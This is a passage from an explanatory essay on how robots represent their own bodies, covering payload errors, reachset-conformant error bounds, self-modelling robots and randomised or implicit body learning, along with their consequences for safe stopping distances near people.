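at the shoulder, and the software doesn't compensate for it. In ordinary work, feedback mostly hides the error, as it did in the braking example. In hand guiding, a person moves the arm directly, and the motors only cancel the weight listed in the body model. Nothing then holds the arm in position, so it sinks.

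The one-joint arm shows how fast this could happen. Friction offsets 3.9 Nm of the torque, leaving about 35 Nm to pull the arm down. The arm and load together have an inertia of about 4.5 kg m², so the load starts to fall at 6.2 m/s², nearly two-thirds of free-fall acceleration. If nobody is holding the arm, the load drops about 28 cm in the first 0.3 seconds.

If the software includes a load that the arm isn't carrying, the motors push up with 39 Nm too much torque and the arm rises. It accelerates at about 21 m/s² at the same point, more than three times as fast as when the software omits a real load, because the motors are moving only the arm's own inertia. After a tenth of a second, it has risen about 11 cm and is moving at 2.1 m/s. Forgetting to delete a load can therefore be more dangerous than forgetting to enter one. Friction in the gears and limits on speed would slow many real arms.

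Universal Robots, a large manufacturer of arms that work near people, warns about these errors. Its *C156 Wrong payload or mounting detected* covers errors on entering Freedrive, the company's hand-guiding mode, and warns that the robot "may move unexpected due to wrong settings." *C155 Robot cannot maintain its position, check if payload is correct* covers an arm that fails to hold still. In *C159 Position deviates from path*, the company reminds users that the payload setting is 0 kg and asks them to make sure this is correct. It adds that a wrong mass or centre of gravity may cause poor performance or protective stops, which a safety function triggers automatically when the robot crosses a limit.

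Measuring the load would largely solve this problem. Identifying a 5 kg load to within 1% would reduce the torque error from 39 Nm to about 0.4 Nm, much less than the friction in the one-joint arm. But someone has to run the identification every time the load changes.

### Bounding the remaining error

Even a carefully measured model leaves some torque unexplained. In Oaki and colleagues' data, the root-mean-square value of the torque that the full 65-parameter model couldn't explain was about 27% of that of the torque itself. They attribute most of the unexplained torque to the coarse position sensors. To guarantee that a robot will stop in time, engineers need a limit on the effect of everything the model leaves out.

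One approach is to search for all the fixed parameter values that agree with every measurement, within a given allowance for noise. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) points out that on real arms this search often finds no such values. Researchers then had to raise the noise allowance by hand, and some discarded readings that were far from the rest. Discarding them is risky in a safety calculation, because the unusual readings may come from the movements that could hurt someone.

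Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich accepts that no fixed set of numbers will fit the robot. They add a disturbance to the model and let it take any value within stated bounds, changing from moment to moment. They then calculate the reachable set, which is all the positions and speeds the robot could have at a given time if the disturbance stays within those bounds.

The next step is conformance checking, which tests whether the model and its bounds cover everything the real machine did. For every recorded run m and every time t, it requires that

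measured output yₘ(t) lies inside the reachable set Rₘ(t)

If even one recorded point falls outside the reachable set, the bounds are too small or the model is wrong. The researchers look for the bounds that give the smallest reachable sets that still enclose every recorded point. If the model is linear and only the bounds are unknown, a computer can find them in seconds.

The braking example shows how this leads to a guarantee. Suppose engineers have corrected the mass to 20 kg, so the model predicts that the arm will slow at 2.5 m/s². They record a hundred emergency stops and find that an allowance of 0.3 m/s² either way covers them all. From 1.5 m/s, the arm could then stop anywhere between 40 and 51 cm away. If only 30 cm is available, the controller must keep the speed below 1.15 m/s. With an exact model, the limit would be 1.22 m/s, so the allowance lowers it by about 6%.

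*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the general rule that a system is safe if its reachable sets never overlap an unsafe region. In the braking example, the unsafe region is the space the person occupies. Exact reachable sets are often too hard to calculate, so researchers usually calculate slightly larger ones. This may make the robot stop unnecessarily, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

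Liu and colleagues tested the method on a real six-joint arm, a Schunk LWA-4P. They recorded 33 minutes and 20 seconds of movement to random targets at various speeds and accelerations. They treated every sampling instant as the start of a new test, which gave them 497,880 test cases per joint. These cases overlap heavily, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate runs.

The researchers compared six models of the arm, some of which included communication delay or the software that estimates joint speed. With large enough bounds, all six covered the recorded data. At the first joint, the simplest model needed an allowance of 2.2 rad/s² for unexplained acceleration, and the most detailed one needed 0.76 rad/s².

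They then had a computer choose new controller settings for each model, aiming for the tightest guaranteed limit on how far a joint could stray from its planned path. For the models without delay, the computer chose such aggressive settings that the real arm became unstable. In the models with delay, aggressive settings made the reachable sets very large, so the computer avoided them. With the most detailed model, every joint stayed inside the predicted sets in the arm's next test run.

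A model that had covered nearly half a million test cases failed once the controller changed. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. A conformant model can support claims about which states a robot will reach, but it doesn't guarantee that a controller stable in the model will be stable on the robot. The behaviour that the new settings triggered also hadn't appeared in the original recordings.

The final guarantee concerns how closely the arm follows its planned path. Showing that the arm will stop before it reaches a person also requires a safe plan and a limit on where the person could move. The guarantee covers an arm moving freely. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) extends the method to robots that make and break contact with objects.

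### Conditions that nobody tested

Critics can object that a bound covers only the conditions in which someone tested the robot. A full guarantee needs conformance over all permitted starting states and commands, which is how *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling* defines it. Liu and colleagues' definition for real machines covers only a series of test cases. Recordings can show that a bound is too small but can't prove it is large enough.

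*Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) describes a mobile robot whose path stayed inside the calculated reachable sets in normal conditions, apart from small deviations. When its wheels were oily, the robot left the sets and hit an obstacle. The researchers had calculated the sets from a simulator and claimed only a probabilistic guarantee, so the collision was not a failure of Althoff's method. But recordings from a real robot with dry wheels would not have captured the effect of the oil either.

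An unreported payload has the same effect. If someone adds 5 kg to the 20 kg arm, its braking deceleration drops to 2.0 m/s², below the tested range of 2.2 to 2.8. At the supposedly safe speed of 1.15 m/s, the arm then needs 33 cm to stop but has only 30 cm.

Testing more conditions is not always safe. *Data-Driven Dynamic Parameter Learning of manipulator robots* (2025) criticises classical identification partly because the special movements it requires can be unsafe for real robots. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately provoking unstable behaviour could endanger the operator as well as the arm. The riskiest movements may therefore be missing from the data.

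Defenders of the method answer with repeated checks. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the engineer runs the robot with its new controller, adds the recordings to the data and checks conformance again. If a point falls outside the reachable set, the engineer recalculates the bounds and the controller. The cycle ends when a new run produces no such point.

The engineer can also widen the bounds in advance to allow for a forgotten load. If the 20 kg arm might be carrying up to 5 kg, and the allowance for everything else stays at 0.3 m/s², the controller would have to assume braking of only 1.7 m/s². With 30 cm available for stopping, the speed limit would then be 1.0 m/s. Allowing for a forgotten load of up to 20 kg would lower the limit to about 0.75 m/s, almost 40% below the limit for an exact model.

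Bounds can also become too wide to use. When Liu and colleagues added the recordings of the unstable arm to the data for the simplest models, the bounds grew so wide that the computer could no longer find a controller within the motors' limits. Adding the delay to the model worked better than widening the bounds, but the researchers needed experience with such arms to know that they should model it.

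The defence is fairly convincing for a factory arm that uses a few known tools on a fixed base, because engineers can test each tool and allow the arm to run only with those. It is less convincing for a mobile robot that picks up unfamiliar objects. Nobody can list every load and floor in advance, and bounds wide enough to cover them all might leave the robot too slow to be useful.

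## The case for robots that learn their own bodies

Hod Lipson, who directs the Creative Machines Lab at Columbia University, wants robots to build their own body models and update them as their bodies change. An engineer's model describes the robot as it was when it was measured, but gears later wear, parts bend and technicians swap components. "We humans cannot afford to constantly baby these robots," Lipson says in Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*.

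Oaki and colleagues thought one identification would probably last at least a month if nobody changed the arm. Lipson is concerned with robots that do change, perhaps with no engineer nearby to repeat the measurements. His student Yuhang Hu gives the examples of a household robot that bends its arm against the furniture and a welding arm that gets knocked out of alignment in a car factory. Either robot would watch itself move, correct its model and carry on working.

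A robot that models its body separately from its tasks could also reuse the body model for every new task. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) point out in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* that a robot's tasks and surroundings change much more often than its body does. Similarly, a tennis player who takes up badminton has to learn new rules, but already knows how to run and hold a racquet.

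Least-squares identification only partly meets this need, because an engineer must first specify how many links the robot has and how they connect. If a leg snaps off, the equations may be wrong as well as the numbers in them. Lipson's robots are designed to learn some of this structure too, although they usually start with some help.

### Choosing between rival bodies

In 2006 at Cornell, Lipson, Josh Bongard and Viktor Zykov built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. It had sensors for its joint angles and the tilt of its main body, but no description of how its limbs fitted together. The robot made a random movement and recorded the tilt. A program then searched for 15 candidate bodies that tilted in much the same way in simulation.

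The program next looked for a movement for which its candidate body models predicted different results. Suppose two candidates differ only in the length of one lower leg, 10 cm in the first and 5 cm in the second. Waving that leg in the air would barely tilt either body, so it would do little to distinguish them. Pushing the leg against the floor might tilt the first body by 8° and the second by 3°. If the real robot then tilts by 7°, the longer leg is the better guess. The robot carried out the chosen movement and the program revised its candidates, and they repeated this until the robot had made 16 movements. The program then used the best candidate to plan a way of walking.

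The researchers ran this procedure 30 times and compared it with two versions that used random movements. With chosen movements, the program found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of the 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for the random versions, but most runs still ended with the wrong arrangement. The robot also couldn't check its answer directly. Disagreement among its candidate models correlated with their error, but only at about 0.4.

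To test how the robot handled damage, the researchers removed the lower part of one leg. The program kept the arrangement of limbs it had already found and adjusted only their sizes. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, and the program's estimates were off by an average of 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the random versions. The robot then found a new gait and moved forward again. Its designers had supplied a few "hints about physics", according to Quanta Magazine (2019), so it had not learned everything from scratch.

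### From the hand to the whole body

Lipson and Robert Kwiatkowski later replaced the competing candidates with a neural network. Their four-joint arm made about 1,000 random movements and recorded 100 points along each (Evarts 2019, *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*). After less than 35 hours of training, the model matched the real arm to within about 4 cm.

The arm used this model to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44% of the time without feedback. As in the braking example, feedback hid much of the model's error. For the damage test, the researchers replaced one part with a 3D-printed piece that extended the gripper and changed its angle. The robot detected the change, retrained its model and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

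A planner also needs to predict where the elbow will go. Chen and colleagues criticised earlier learned models for predicting only limited aspects of the body, such as the position of the hand. Their own network, published in 2022, takes a point in space and a set of joint angles and predicts whether the robot's body would occupy that point. To check a movement for collisions, the planner uses the network to test points inside an obstacle with the joint angles at each stage of the movement. If the network predicts that the body would occupy any of those points, some part of the robot would hit the obstacle.

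The arm learned a model of its body by moving while surrounded by five cameras. Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) reports that the model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace and took about three hours to learn. That time is hard to reconcile with the preprint, in which Chen and colleagues describe collecting 7,888 samples at about eight seconds each, or 17.5 hours in total, and then training for a day. Their damage tests involved a stuck motor and a stick attached to the arm, and recovery took about eight minutes, so updating a model after damage can evidently be much quicker than learning one from scratch.

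Lipson calls self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", though he told Columbia Engineering that this robot's version was trivial compared with a human's. Columbia Engineering's *Robot that can perceive its body has self-awareness, claim researchers* (2022) reports that others disagree. Another Columbia Engineering article quotes an academic who foresaw useful applications "but not self-awareness".

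Five calibrated depth cameras are a lot of equipment for a robot meant to look after itself. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson used one ordinary camera instead. A fixed camera sees only one side of an arm, but turning the arm at its base gives the same views as moving the camera around a stationary arm. The researchers wrote the rotations of the first two joints into the model by hand, and the network learned the effects of the other two.

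For each pixel, the network considers 64 points along the camera's line of sight. It estimates whether the arm fills each point and whether the camera could see the arm there. It then multiplies the two estimates for each point and adds up the results to predict the arm's silhouette. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and real silhouettes. The researchers used 10,000 images for training and validation, all showing a black or black-and-blue arm against a plain background.

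The researchers then fitted the arm with a bent link to simulate damage from an overload. The real silhouette no longer matched the prediction, which revealed the damage. They retrained the model on sets of 10 to 10,000 new images, and its predicted shape followed the bent arm again. But they judged the recovery from two-dimensional images, because they had no direct measurement of the arm's three-dimensional shape.

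### A good picture can hide a wrong joint

*Analytic Robot Self-Model*, from October 2026, gives a reason to distrust that kind of evidence. It compares two models of a simulated Panda arm that looked the same but had different joint axes, the lines about which the joints turn. The models produced images of almost equal quality, and changing the background from white to black reversed which one scored higher. Yet one model mispredicted the gripper's position by an average of 34.2 mm, and the other by 2.5 mm.

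The planning software gave no warning either. For each target, it searched for joint angles that would bring the gripper there according to the model, and with both models the predicted position was within about 0.03 mm of the target. When the simulated arm carried out the commands, it missed by an average of 7.6 mm with the worse model and 2.3 mm with the better one. A body model can therefore be inaccurate even if it reproduces the robot's camera images and lets the planner find precise solutions. Checking its accuracy requires measuring where the arm went, independently of the model.

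The better model got its joint axes from measurements of the gripper's position and orientation before and after a single joint turned. When only one joint turns, the gripper's movement depends on that joint's axis and angle, so the axis can be worked out from the measurements. The researchers used this method on a real six-joint arm, with an external camera tracking a marker on the end. Across 15 test postures, the learned model's predictions of the marker's position had a median error of 6.4 mm. A version of the nominal model that the researchers had calibrated was off by 11.7 mm. The learned model was more accurate in 13 of the 15 postures.

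That good result for the learned model did not carry over to reaching. On the 12 targets that both models could handle, the median miss without feedback was 6.0 mm with the learned model and 4.8 mm with the nominal one. The targets were few and kept every joint within 20° of its zero position, so neither comparison shows which model would be better across the arm's whole range. Feedback from the marker reduced the learned model's median miss from 6.2 to 4.3 mm on its 14 reachable targets.

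This robot also had much more help than a robot watching itself in a mirror. The researchers told it which links were connected, calibrated the cameras and supplied the marker measurements. The method is perhaps best seen as a partly automated form of the engineers' approach.

### Learning the right body

The earlier visual experiments assumed that the only moving body in view was the robot's own. A robot that works among people could learn its body model from someone else's movements. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, from June 2026, addresses this using a fixed camera in front of a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints.

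The central idea came from research on human body perception. Infants as young as three to five months can detect when the limb movements they feel match the ones they see. Children also learn to tell themselves from others before they develop a detailed representation of their bodies, and the researchers trained the robot in the same order.

The network learns to pick out the robot from training images without labels. The robot's joint readings should match one of the two bodies in the current image, but they are unlikely to match either body in an image from another moment. The network is trained to match readings and images from the same moment, so it has to rely on the body that moves with the joints. It picked out the robot in 99.7% of real test images that also showed a person. In simulated scenes with a second, identical humanoid, where appearance could not distinguish the two, it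 was right 99.5% of the time.

The researchers then used the selected outlines to train a model of the space the body occupies. When they swapped the robot's outline for the other body's in 10% of the training images, the learned body still looked roughly right but began to include a faint "ghost" where the other body stood. With half the outlines wrong, the model was useless. A ghost like this could be dangerous if software removes the robot's body from the camera image before looking for obstacles, because it might remove part of a person as well.

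With the correctly learned model, the robot's hand came within 10 cm of a small lamp, close enough to switch it on, in 44 of 50 attempts. The average miss was 5.1 cm. The robot also reached the lamp through a round hole in a board in 10 of 14 attempts. This is impressive for a robot that started without a drawing of its own body, but factory operators would want much smaller errors if a person's hand were beside the lamp.

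### Shape without mass

Most of these models describe where the body is but not how heavy it is or how hard its motors can push, so they would not correct the wrong mass in the braking example. If the heavy arm and a light one have the same shape, the camera records the same silhouette for both at every set of joint angles. The learned model would be equally accurate for both, although the heavy arm needs four times the distance to stop.

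More images of the same kind would not help. In the single-camera experiment, Hu and colleagues saved an image only after each joint had come within half a degree of its target, so the recordings show the positions the arm reached but not the effort needed to reach them. If a heavy tool looked different, the robot could detect that its own outline had changed, but it still couldn't tell whether the tool weighed 1 kg or 15 kg.

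The researchers call their humanoid's model geometric rather than physical, and say that standing unaided requires reasoning about gravity and contact. Existing humanoids that copy people's movements while standing unaided rely on dynamic models that engineers supplied.

A robot can learn how its body moves as well as what shape it is. Hu and colleagues built a walking robot with 12 motors and a camera pointing at the ground. Its network takes the last five images and a proposed set of motor commands, and predicts how far the body will move and turn. The software compares about 100 sets of commands in parallel and picks the one with the best predicted result. The researchers argue that the network implicitly learns weight, friction and motor delay, because they all affect the motion.

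In the damage test, researchers cut the last segment of the robot's right hind leg in half. With the old model, the robot veered to the right, and the difference between its predicted and actual motion showed that something was wrong. It then made exploratory movements for about 30 minutes, collecting 7,000 steps of data. After retraining, it could walk forward again.

This is a learned model of mass only in a limited sense. The network first trained in a simulator, where the researchers had entered the measured mass of every component. Later retraining used the robot's own experience, but nobody can read a mass from the network to calculate a stopping distance.

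A similar network probably wouldn't help the heavy arm either. Because feedback hides the extra mass in gentle movements, a network trained on those movements would learn that the arm follows its commands. To predict from motion alone that an emergency stop will fail, the network would need examples of hard stops with the heavy load.

Slow updates are another problem for vision-based control. The walking robot's software ran about five times a second. A gripper moving at 1.5 m/s travels 30 cm between updates, the entire distance to the person in the braking example. MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* describes a system that learns by watching a robot how commands move each of its parts, then controls the robot with one camera at about 12 updates a second. At that rate, the gripper would travel about 12 cm between updates. Faster feedback loops in the joints could still react between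 updates, but without the camera's information.

Measuring force would be a more direct remedy. Hu and colleagues propose adding sensors for joint torque or motor current in future work, mainly for flexible robots whose shape changes under load. With those readings, a robot could also estimate the masses of its own parts by the same methods engineers use. This would be consistent with Lipson's argument. ε-WM, the learned model that adapted when a UR5e's joint friction dropped, already accounts for more than geometry.

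The objection rules out relying on the visual models for braking, but it does not refute Lipson's larger argument. Robots do bend links and acquire new tools, and a model that detects a changed outline can prevent some collisions that a model with the right masses but the wrong shape would cause.

### Moving before the model is right

A robot has to move to learn its body, and at first it moves with a poor model or none. Researchers call these random movements "motor babbling". They are a reasonable way to collect data in an empty laboratory, but they are worrying near people because the robot can't reliably predict where its arm will go. A damaged robot that starts babbling may be at its most dangerous just after it discovers the damage. The experiments measured accuracy and recovery, so they provide little evidence about the risk to someone standing nearby.

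One reply is that a robot can learn from very few movements if it chooses them well. The 2006 robot made only 16 movements, whereas recovering from damage by physical trial and error can take hundreds or thousands. In Machine Design's *Self-aware robot adapts to injury*, Bongard gives the example of a damaged robot on Mars, which could harm itself further by "thrashing around in the sand".

But the method needs fewer movements because it chooses those whose results are hardest to predict. If one candidate body predicts that the arm will stop short of a bystander and another predicts that it will hit them, the program is more likely to choose that movement. A safer program could consider only movements that every remaining candidate predicts will be harmless. Even that would offer limited protection if all the candidates were wrong, and the 2006 program ended with the wrong arrangement of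 limbs in 17 of its 30 runs before the robot was damaged.

Another reply is to restrict the movements. The walking robot's random commands came from a gait generator that Hu and colleagues designed to exclude hazardous actions. The single-camera arm had a cruder safeguard. If a joint had not come close to its target within one second, the software treated this as a collision and stopped movement in that direction.

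How safe that is depends on the arm. This arm's small motors can deliver about 2.5 Nm, so a joint pushing on someone 40 cm from its axis would exert about 6 N, roughly the weight of a 600 g bag of flour. One of the Panda's 87 Nm joints could exert more than 200 N at the same distance. Taking a second to detect contact might be acceptable with the first arm but not with the second. Detection that late also wouldn't soften the initial impact.

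Robots can do some of their exploring in simulation, as the walking robot did, but a simulator that matches the body before it was damaged cannot reveal the damage. Robots could also learn without babbling, from the movements they make during ordinary work. That seems promising for slow wear and small changes in shape, but less useful for emergency stops, which may be rare in ordinary work.

Perhaps the best reply is that a robot can detect a problem without trying to fix it immediately. Columbia Engineering suggests that a factory robot might notice something isn't moving properly and either compensate or call for help. Around people, the robot should usually call for help first. It could stop, wait until everyone has left the area, and then explore its body at low speed.

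Someone would also have to decide when to let people back in. The bounds that Althoff's group calculates apply to a particular model and controller, so a robot that rewrites its body model can invalidate the old guarantee. Evarts quotes Lipson and Kwiatkowski's warning that greater self-awareness in machines "implies some loss of control". The robot could still do most of the measuring, and an engineer could recover some of that control by keeping the old speed limits and repeating the conformance check on fresh recordings before putting the new model into use.

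## The case for training on many bodies without an explicit model

Most researchers who train robots today use enough variation in training that the policy should work on whatever body it controls. They don't measure the body precisely or have the robot build a model of it. On this view, a robot doesn't need a figure for the weight of its arm, just as a person can carry a suitcase without knowing that it weighs 19 kg.

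Training these policies can still require an explicit model of the body. Many of them learn by trial and error in a simulator, where an engineer has to specify the body's masses, joints and motors. But the policy itself contains no such list, and whatever it has learned about the body is spread across the weights of a neural network.

### Randomising the simulated body

Domain randomisation changes the simulator between practice runs so that the policy can't rely on any particular version of it. In an early example, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), a seven-joint arm learned to push a puck to a target on a table. Before each run, the program drew new values for 95 parameters, including the mass of every link, the damping of every joint and the friction of the puck. Link masses ranged from a quarter to four times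 the default. The delay between commands also varied during the run.

Training looks for the policy with the highest average score:

maximise E_μ [ E( total reward | μ ) ]

Here μ is one draw of the parameters, the inner average covers runs with that draw, and the outer average covers all the draws.

The most successful policy also had a memory of recent observations and commands, which let it adjust to how the current arm was responding. On the real arm, it left the puck within 7 cm of the target in 89% of 28 attempts. A policy with the same training but no memory succeeded in 67% of 12 attempts, and one with neither memory nor randomisation failed all 10.

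When Peng and colleagues kept the link masses fixed in training but varied everything else, success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64%. Keeping the delay fixed instead cut it to 29%, so varying the delay seems to have mattered more than varying the masses for this task. The heavy arm in the braking example, at four times its modelled mass, would only just fall within the range of masses they trained on, and their puck-pushing task didn't require an emergency stop.

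### Learning how the motors respond

Varying the masses won't help much if every simulated body has the same unrealistic motors. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) faced this problem with ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Its motors drive the joints through springs, and an earlier model of this kind of actuator needed nearly a hundred parameters.

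The researchers instead trained a small neural network to predict the torque at a joint from the joint's speed and its distance from the commanded angle, using the current readings and those from 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. Collecting the data took less than four minutes, because all 12 joints could supply it at once. The network's average error was 0.74 Nm, compared with 3.55 Nm for a model that assumed the motors delivered any torque instantly. When the researchers tested both on movements produced by their trained policies, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74 Nm.

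With this network in the simulator, the researchers trained policies that made the real robot walk, get up after a fall and run at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than its previous record. Policies trained with either the instant-torque model or a conventional model that the researchers had tuned for more than a week could not take a step without falling. The robot's limbs shook violently, probably because the models did not account properly for the delays.

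This early success partly supports measuring the body, because the method failed without the actuator network, which is itself a body model learned from measured torques. Hwangbo and colleagues also took the link masses from computer drawings. They expected errors of up to about 20% and trained on 30 versions of the robot with link masses varied by up to 15% either way. The randomised range served as an error bound, although it was narrower than the error they expected.

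The policies were still fairly tolerant of changes to the real robot. Over three months of heavy use, they kept working despite equipment changes that altered its weight by roughly 2 kg and a newly installed drive with a spring three times as stiff.

### Inferring the body from recent motion

A policy that trains on many bodies but can't tell them apart must act as though it has the worst one. In the braking example, with 30 cm to stop in, a 20 kg arm must stay below 1.22 m/s, while a 5 kg arm could move at 2.45 m/s. A policy that doesn't know which arm it is driving must keep to the lower speed with both. Researchers often complain that randomisation makes robots overly cautious in this way.

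*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called rapid motor adaptation. In the simulator, a walking policy has access to 17 numbers that a real robot wouldn't have, which describe the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. One network compresses these into eight numbers, which the policy uses to adjust its walk. Another network then learns to estimate the same eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's movements and commands. On the real robot, the policy uses this estimate, which the network updates ten times a second.

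The method works because a load changes how the joints respond. The researchers used the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg, whose joint controller calculates

torque = 55 × (target angle − actual angle) − 0.8 × joint speed

A stationary joint that has to hold up an extra 5.5 Nm settles 0.1 radians, or almost 6°, away from where it would otherwise rest. In the braking example, feedback masked the extra weight by making the arm follow its plan. This controller is soft enough that the weight shows up as a gap between the commanded and actual angles.

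The robot had trained with loads of up to 6 kg, but in tests of five trials each, it carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate. Without the adaptation network, it rarely fell but stopped moving forward with more than 8 kg. With the manufacturer's controller, it began to struggle at 8 kg, and it sagged and eventually fell as the load increased.

Kumar and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for leaving the body model implicit. In simulation, their method succeeded in 73.5% of runs, close to the 76.2% for a policy given the true conditions. A version that estimated the 17 physical values succeeded in only 56.5%, less than the 62.4% for a policy that relied on randomisation alone. The researchers argue that the eight numbers don't have to be correct as long as they lead to the right action. Different bodies can produce the same movement, like the 4 kg and 5 kg arms that exerted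 the same gravity torque. A network that has to choose between such bodies can make errors that wouldn't affect how the robot walks.

The estimates can still be wrong in ways that matter. For the two-legged robot Cassie, *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) added another round of training in which the policy used the imperfect estimates, so it could learn to allow for their errors.

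### Learning a correction from real motion

Newer work builds on the methods from 2017 to 2022. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used basic randomisation to train a Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate human movements, then corrected the simulator with recordings from the real robot.

They ran the trained policies on the robot while a motion capture system recorded what it did. When they replayed the recorded commands in the simulator, the simulated robot moved differently. A second network learned to adjust each command until the simulated motion matched the recording:

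next simulated state = simulator(state, command + correction)

Suppose the simulated motors are stronger than the real ones, so the simulated robot can jump and the real one can't. The network then learns to weaken the leg commands in the simulator. The policy is trained in this corrected simulator, so it learns to cope with weaker legs. The researchers leave the correction out on the real robot because its motors are already weaker.

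The correction reduced the average error in the position of the robot's body from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a movement absent from its training data. Gao and colleagues compared their method with conventional identification only with a second simulator in place of the real robot. After one second of replayed motion, the error was 37.9 mm with the correction, 77.6 mm with identification and 80.8 mm with neither. Their version of identification fitted only the mass and centre of mass of the robot's base and the strength of its joint controllers, so a more thorough version might have done better.

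Correcting all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recordings on real robots, but the agile movements overheated the motors and two G1s broke. The researchers therefore made 100 recordings and corrected only the ankles. The correction also applies to the robot's body as it was during those recordings. If someone put a heavy backpack on the robot, the researchers would probably need new recordings, and the robot would have to make them before its policy was corrected for the added weight.

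### One model for several robots

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take images and an instruction and output robot motions. They can learn from data that people collected on several real robots, instead of from invented variations of one body. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes a single model that controls a two-armed ALOHA robot, a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid without separate training for each.

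A training recipe called motion transfer aligns the data from different robots and extracts what their movements have in common. Researchers tested it by giving each robot tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. Models trained with the full recipe did much better than models trained on one robot's data, which did poorly. For the humanoid, most of the benefit came from simply adding the other robots' data. The researchers suggest that the alignment may work less well when the bodies are very different.

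In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a smaller model could adapt to new two-armed robots in a few hours, "typically with less than 200 examples". According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), this works even when the new robot has a drastically different shape and different sensors. Google DeepMind had trained the 2025 version only for ALOHA robots before adapting it to others.

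The new version learns new bodies faster. In Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), its success rate on the SO101 robot rises from 6.7% to 53.3% as training per task increases, while the older version reaches only 6.7%. On the Dexmate robot, the new version rises from 24.4% to 75.6%, while the older one reaches 33.3%. Even at its best, the new version failed in almost half its attempts on the SO101 and about a quarter on the Dexmate. The card doesn't describe how it failed, so some of these failures may have had nothing to do with the robot's body.

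One model can drive very different robots without being told what they weigh, partly because it doesn't control the forces. Zhang and Deng (2026) explain in *Neuro Inspired Robotics* that nearly all VLAs output positions, which a separate servo controller turns into motor torque, up to a thousand times a second. The command "move the hand here" can therefore be the same for a light arm and a heavy one.

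But the same target can produce a different movement if the servo settings change. Zhang and Deng warn that policies therefore transfer poorly to different actuators unless engineers model or randomise the motors' response. The servo also can't distinguish an obstacle from an intended contact. If a person blocks the arm, the position error grows and the servo pushes harder, until something gives way or the robot reaches a limit.

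Humanoids often have another layer between the vision-language-action model (VLA) and the joints. In *CLIFT* (2026), a VLA gives a Unitree G1 target angles for its arms and hands, and a walking speed and direction. A separate trained controller keeps the robot balanced and moves the joints. The VLA plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and makes a new plan only after the robot has carried out the old one. Much of what the robot has learned about its own dynamics is presumably in the controller.

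### Predicting where the body will appear

Training can also focus a model on its body without giving it equations. *SelfWAM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from FastWAM, a model that learns to choose a robot's actions and predict future camera images. FastWAM's image predictor received the current scene and the instruction, but not the commands the robot was about to carry out. The predictor could therefore learn how a task usually unfolds without learning what a particular command does.

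SelfWAM makes two changes. It gives the image predictor the commands, and in a tenth of the image-prediction examples it has the predictor produce only the silhouette of the robot's arms. Silhouettes leave out lighting, texture and background, so these examples train the model to predict where the arms will go. The robot doesn't need these predictions while it is working, so the researchers switch them off to save time.

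Giving the predictor the commands made its images much more accurate. When the researchers shifted the commanded joint angles by up to 0.1 radians, FastWAM's predictions hardly changed, while SelfWAM's predicted arm moved in the right direction. The silhouettes contributed very little to this, since the model scored 0.0181 without them and 0.0184 with them on a measure of how much the predicted future changes with the command.

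The silhouettes mattered more for completing tasks. Across 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, FastWAM succeeded 91.84% of the time. Adding the commands alone lowered this to 90.80%, and adding the silhouettes as well raised it to 92.62%. The effect differed greatly between tasks. When the scenes varied, the silhouettes raised success at hanging up a mug from 48% to 65% but lowered success at opening a microwave from 72% to 67%. On a real robot, SelfWAM succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts and FastWAM in 34, but 40 attempts each are too few to establish a difference.

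Adding the silhouettes raised the model's score by 1.8 percentage points, so leaving the body entirely implicit seems to hurt performance. Predicting ordinary images apparently hadn't taught the model everything useful about its body. But the gain is small, and another training run might give a different figure. FastWAM's result is perhaps more revealing, because the model completed almost 92% of the tasks even though its image predictor had never received a command. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict what its own body will do. Like the camera images in Lipson's experiments, the silhouettes contain no information about mass.

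### A body model that nobody can read

Engineers can object that nobody can read a mass from these policies to calculate a safe speed, as with Hu and colleagues' walking robot. The A1's eight numbers have no units, and none of them is simply the payload. A VLA doesn't produce even those numbers. Althoff's group would also have no equations to add error bounds to.

The training objective makes this more worrying, because it rewards good average performance. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the policy lost one point for every step the puck was away from the target, whether the puck had narrowly missed or the arm had hit something. Later researchers often add penalties. Gao and colleagues' policies, for example, lost points for exceeding torque and joint limits. But a policy that works well with 99 simulated bodies and causes a collision with the hundredth can still have a better average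 than a slower policy that never collides. Conformance checking doesn't let good results with some bodies offset a collision with another.

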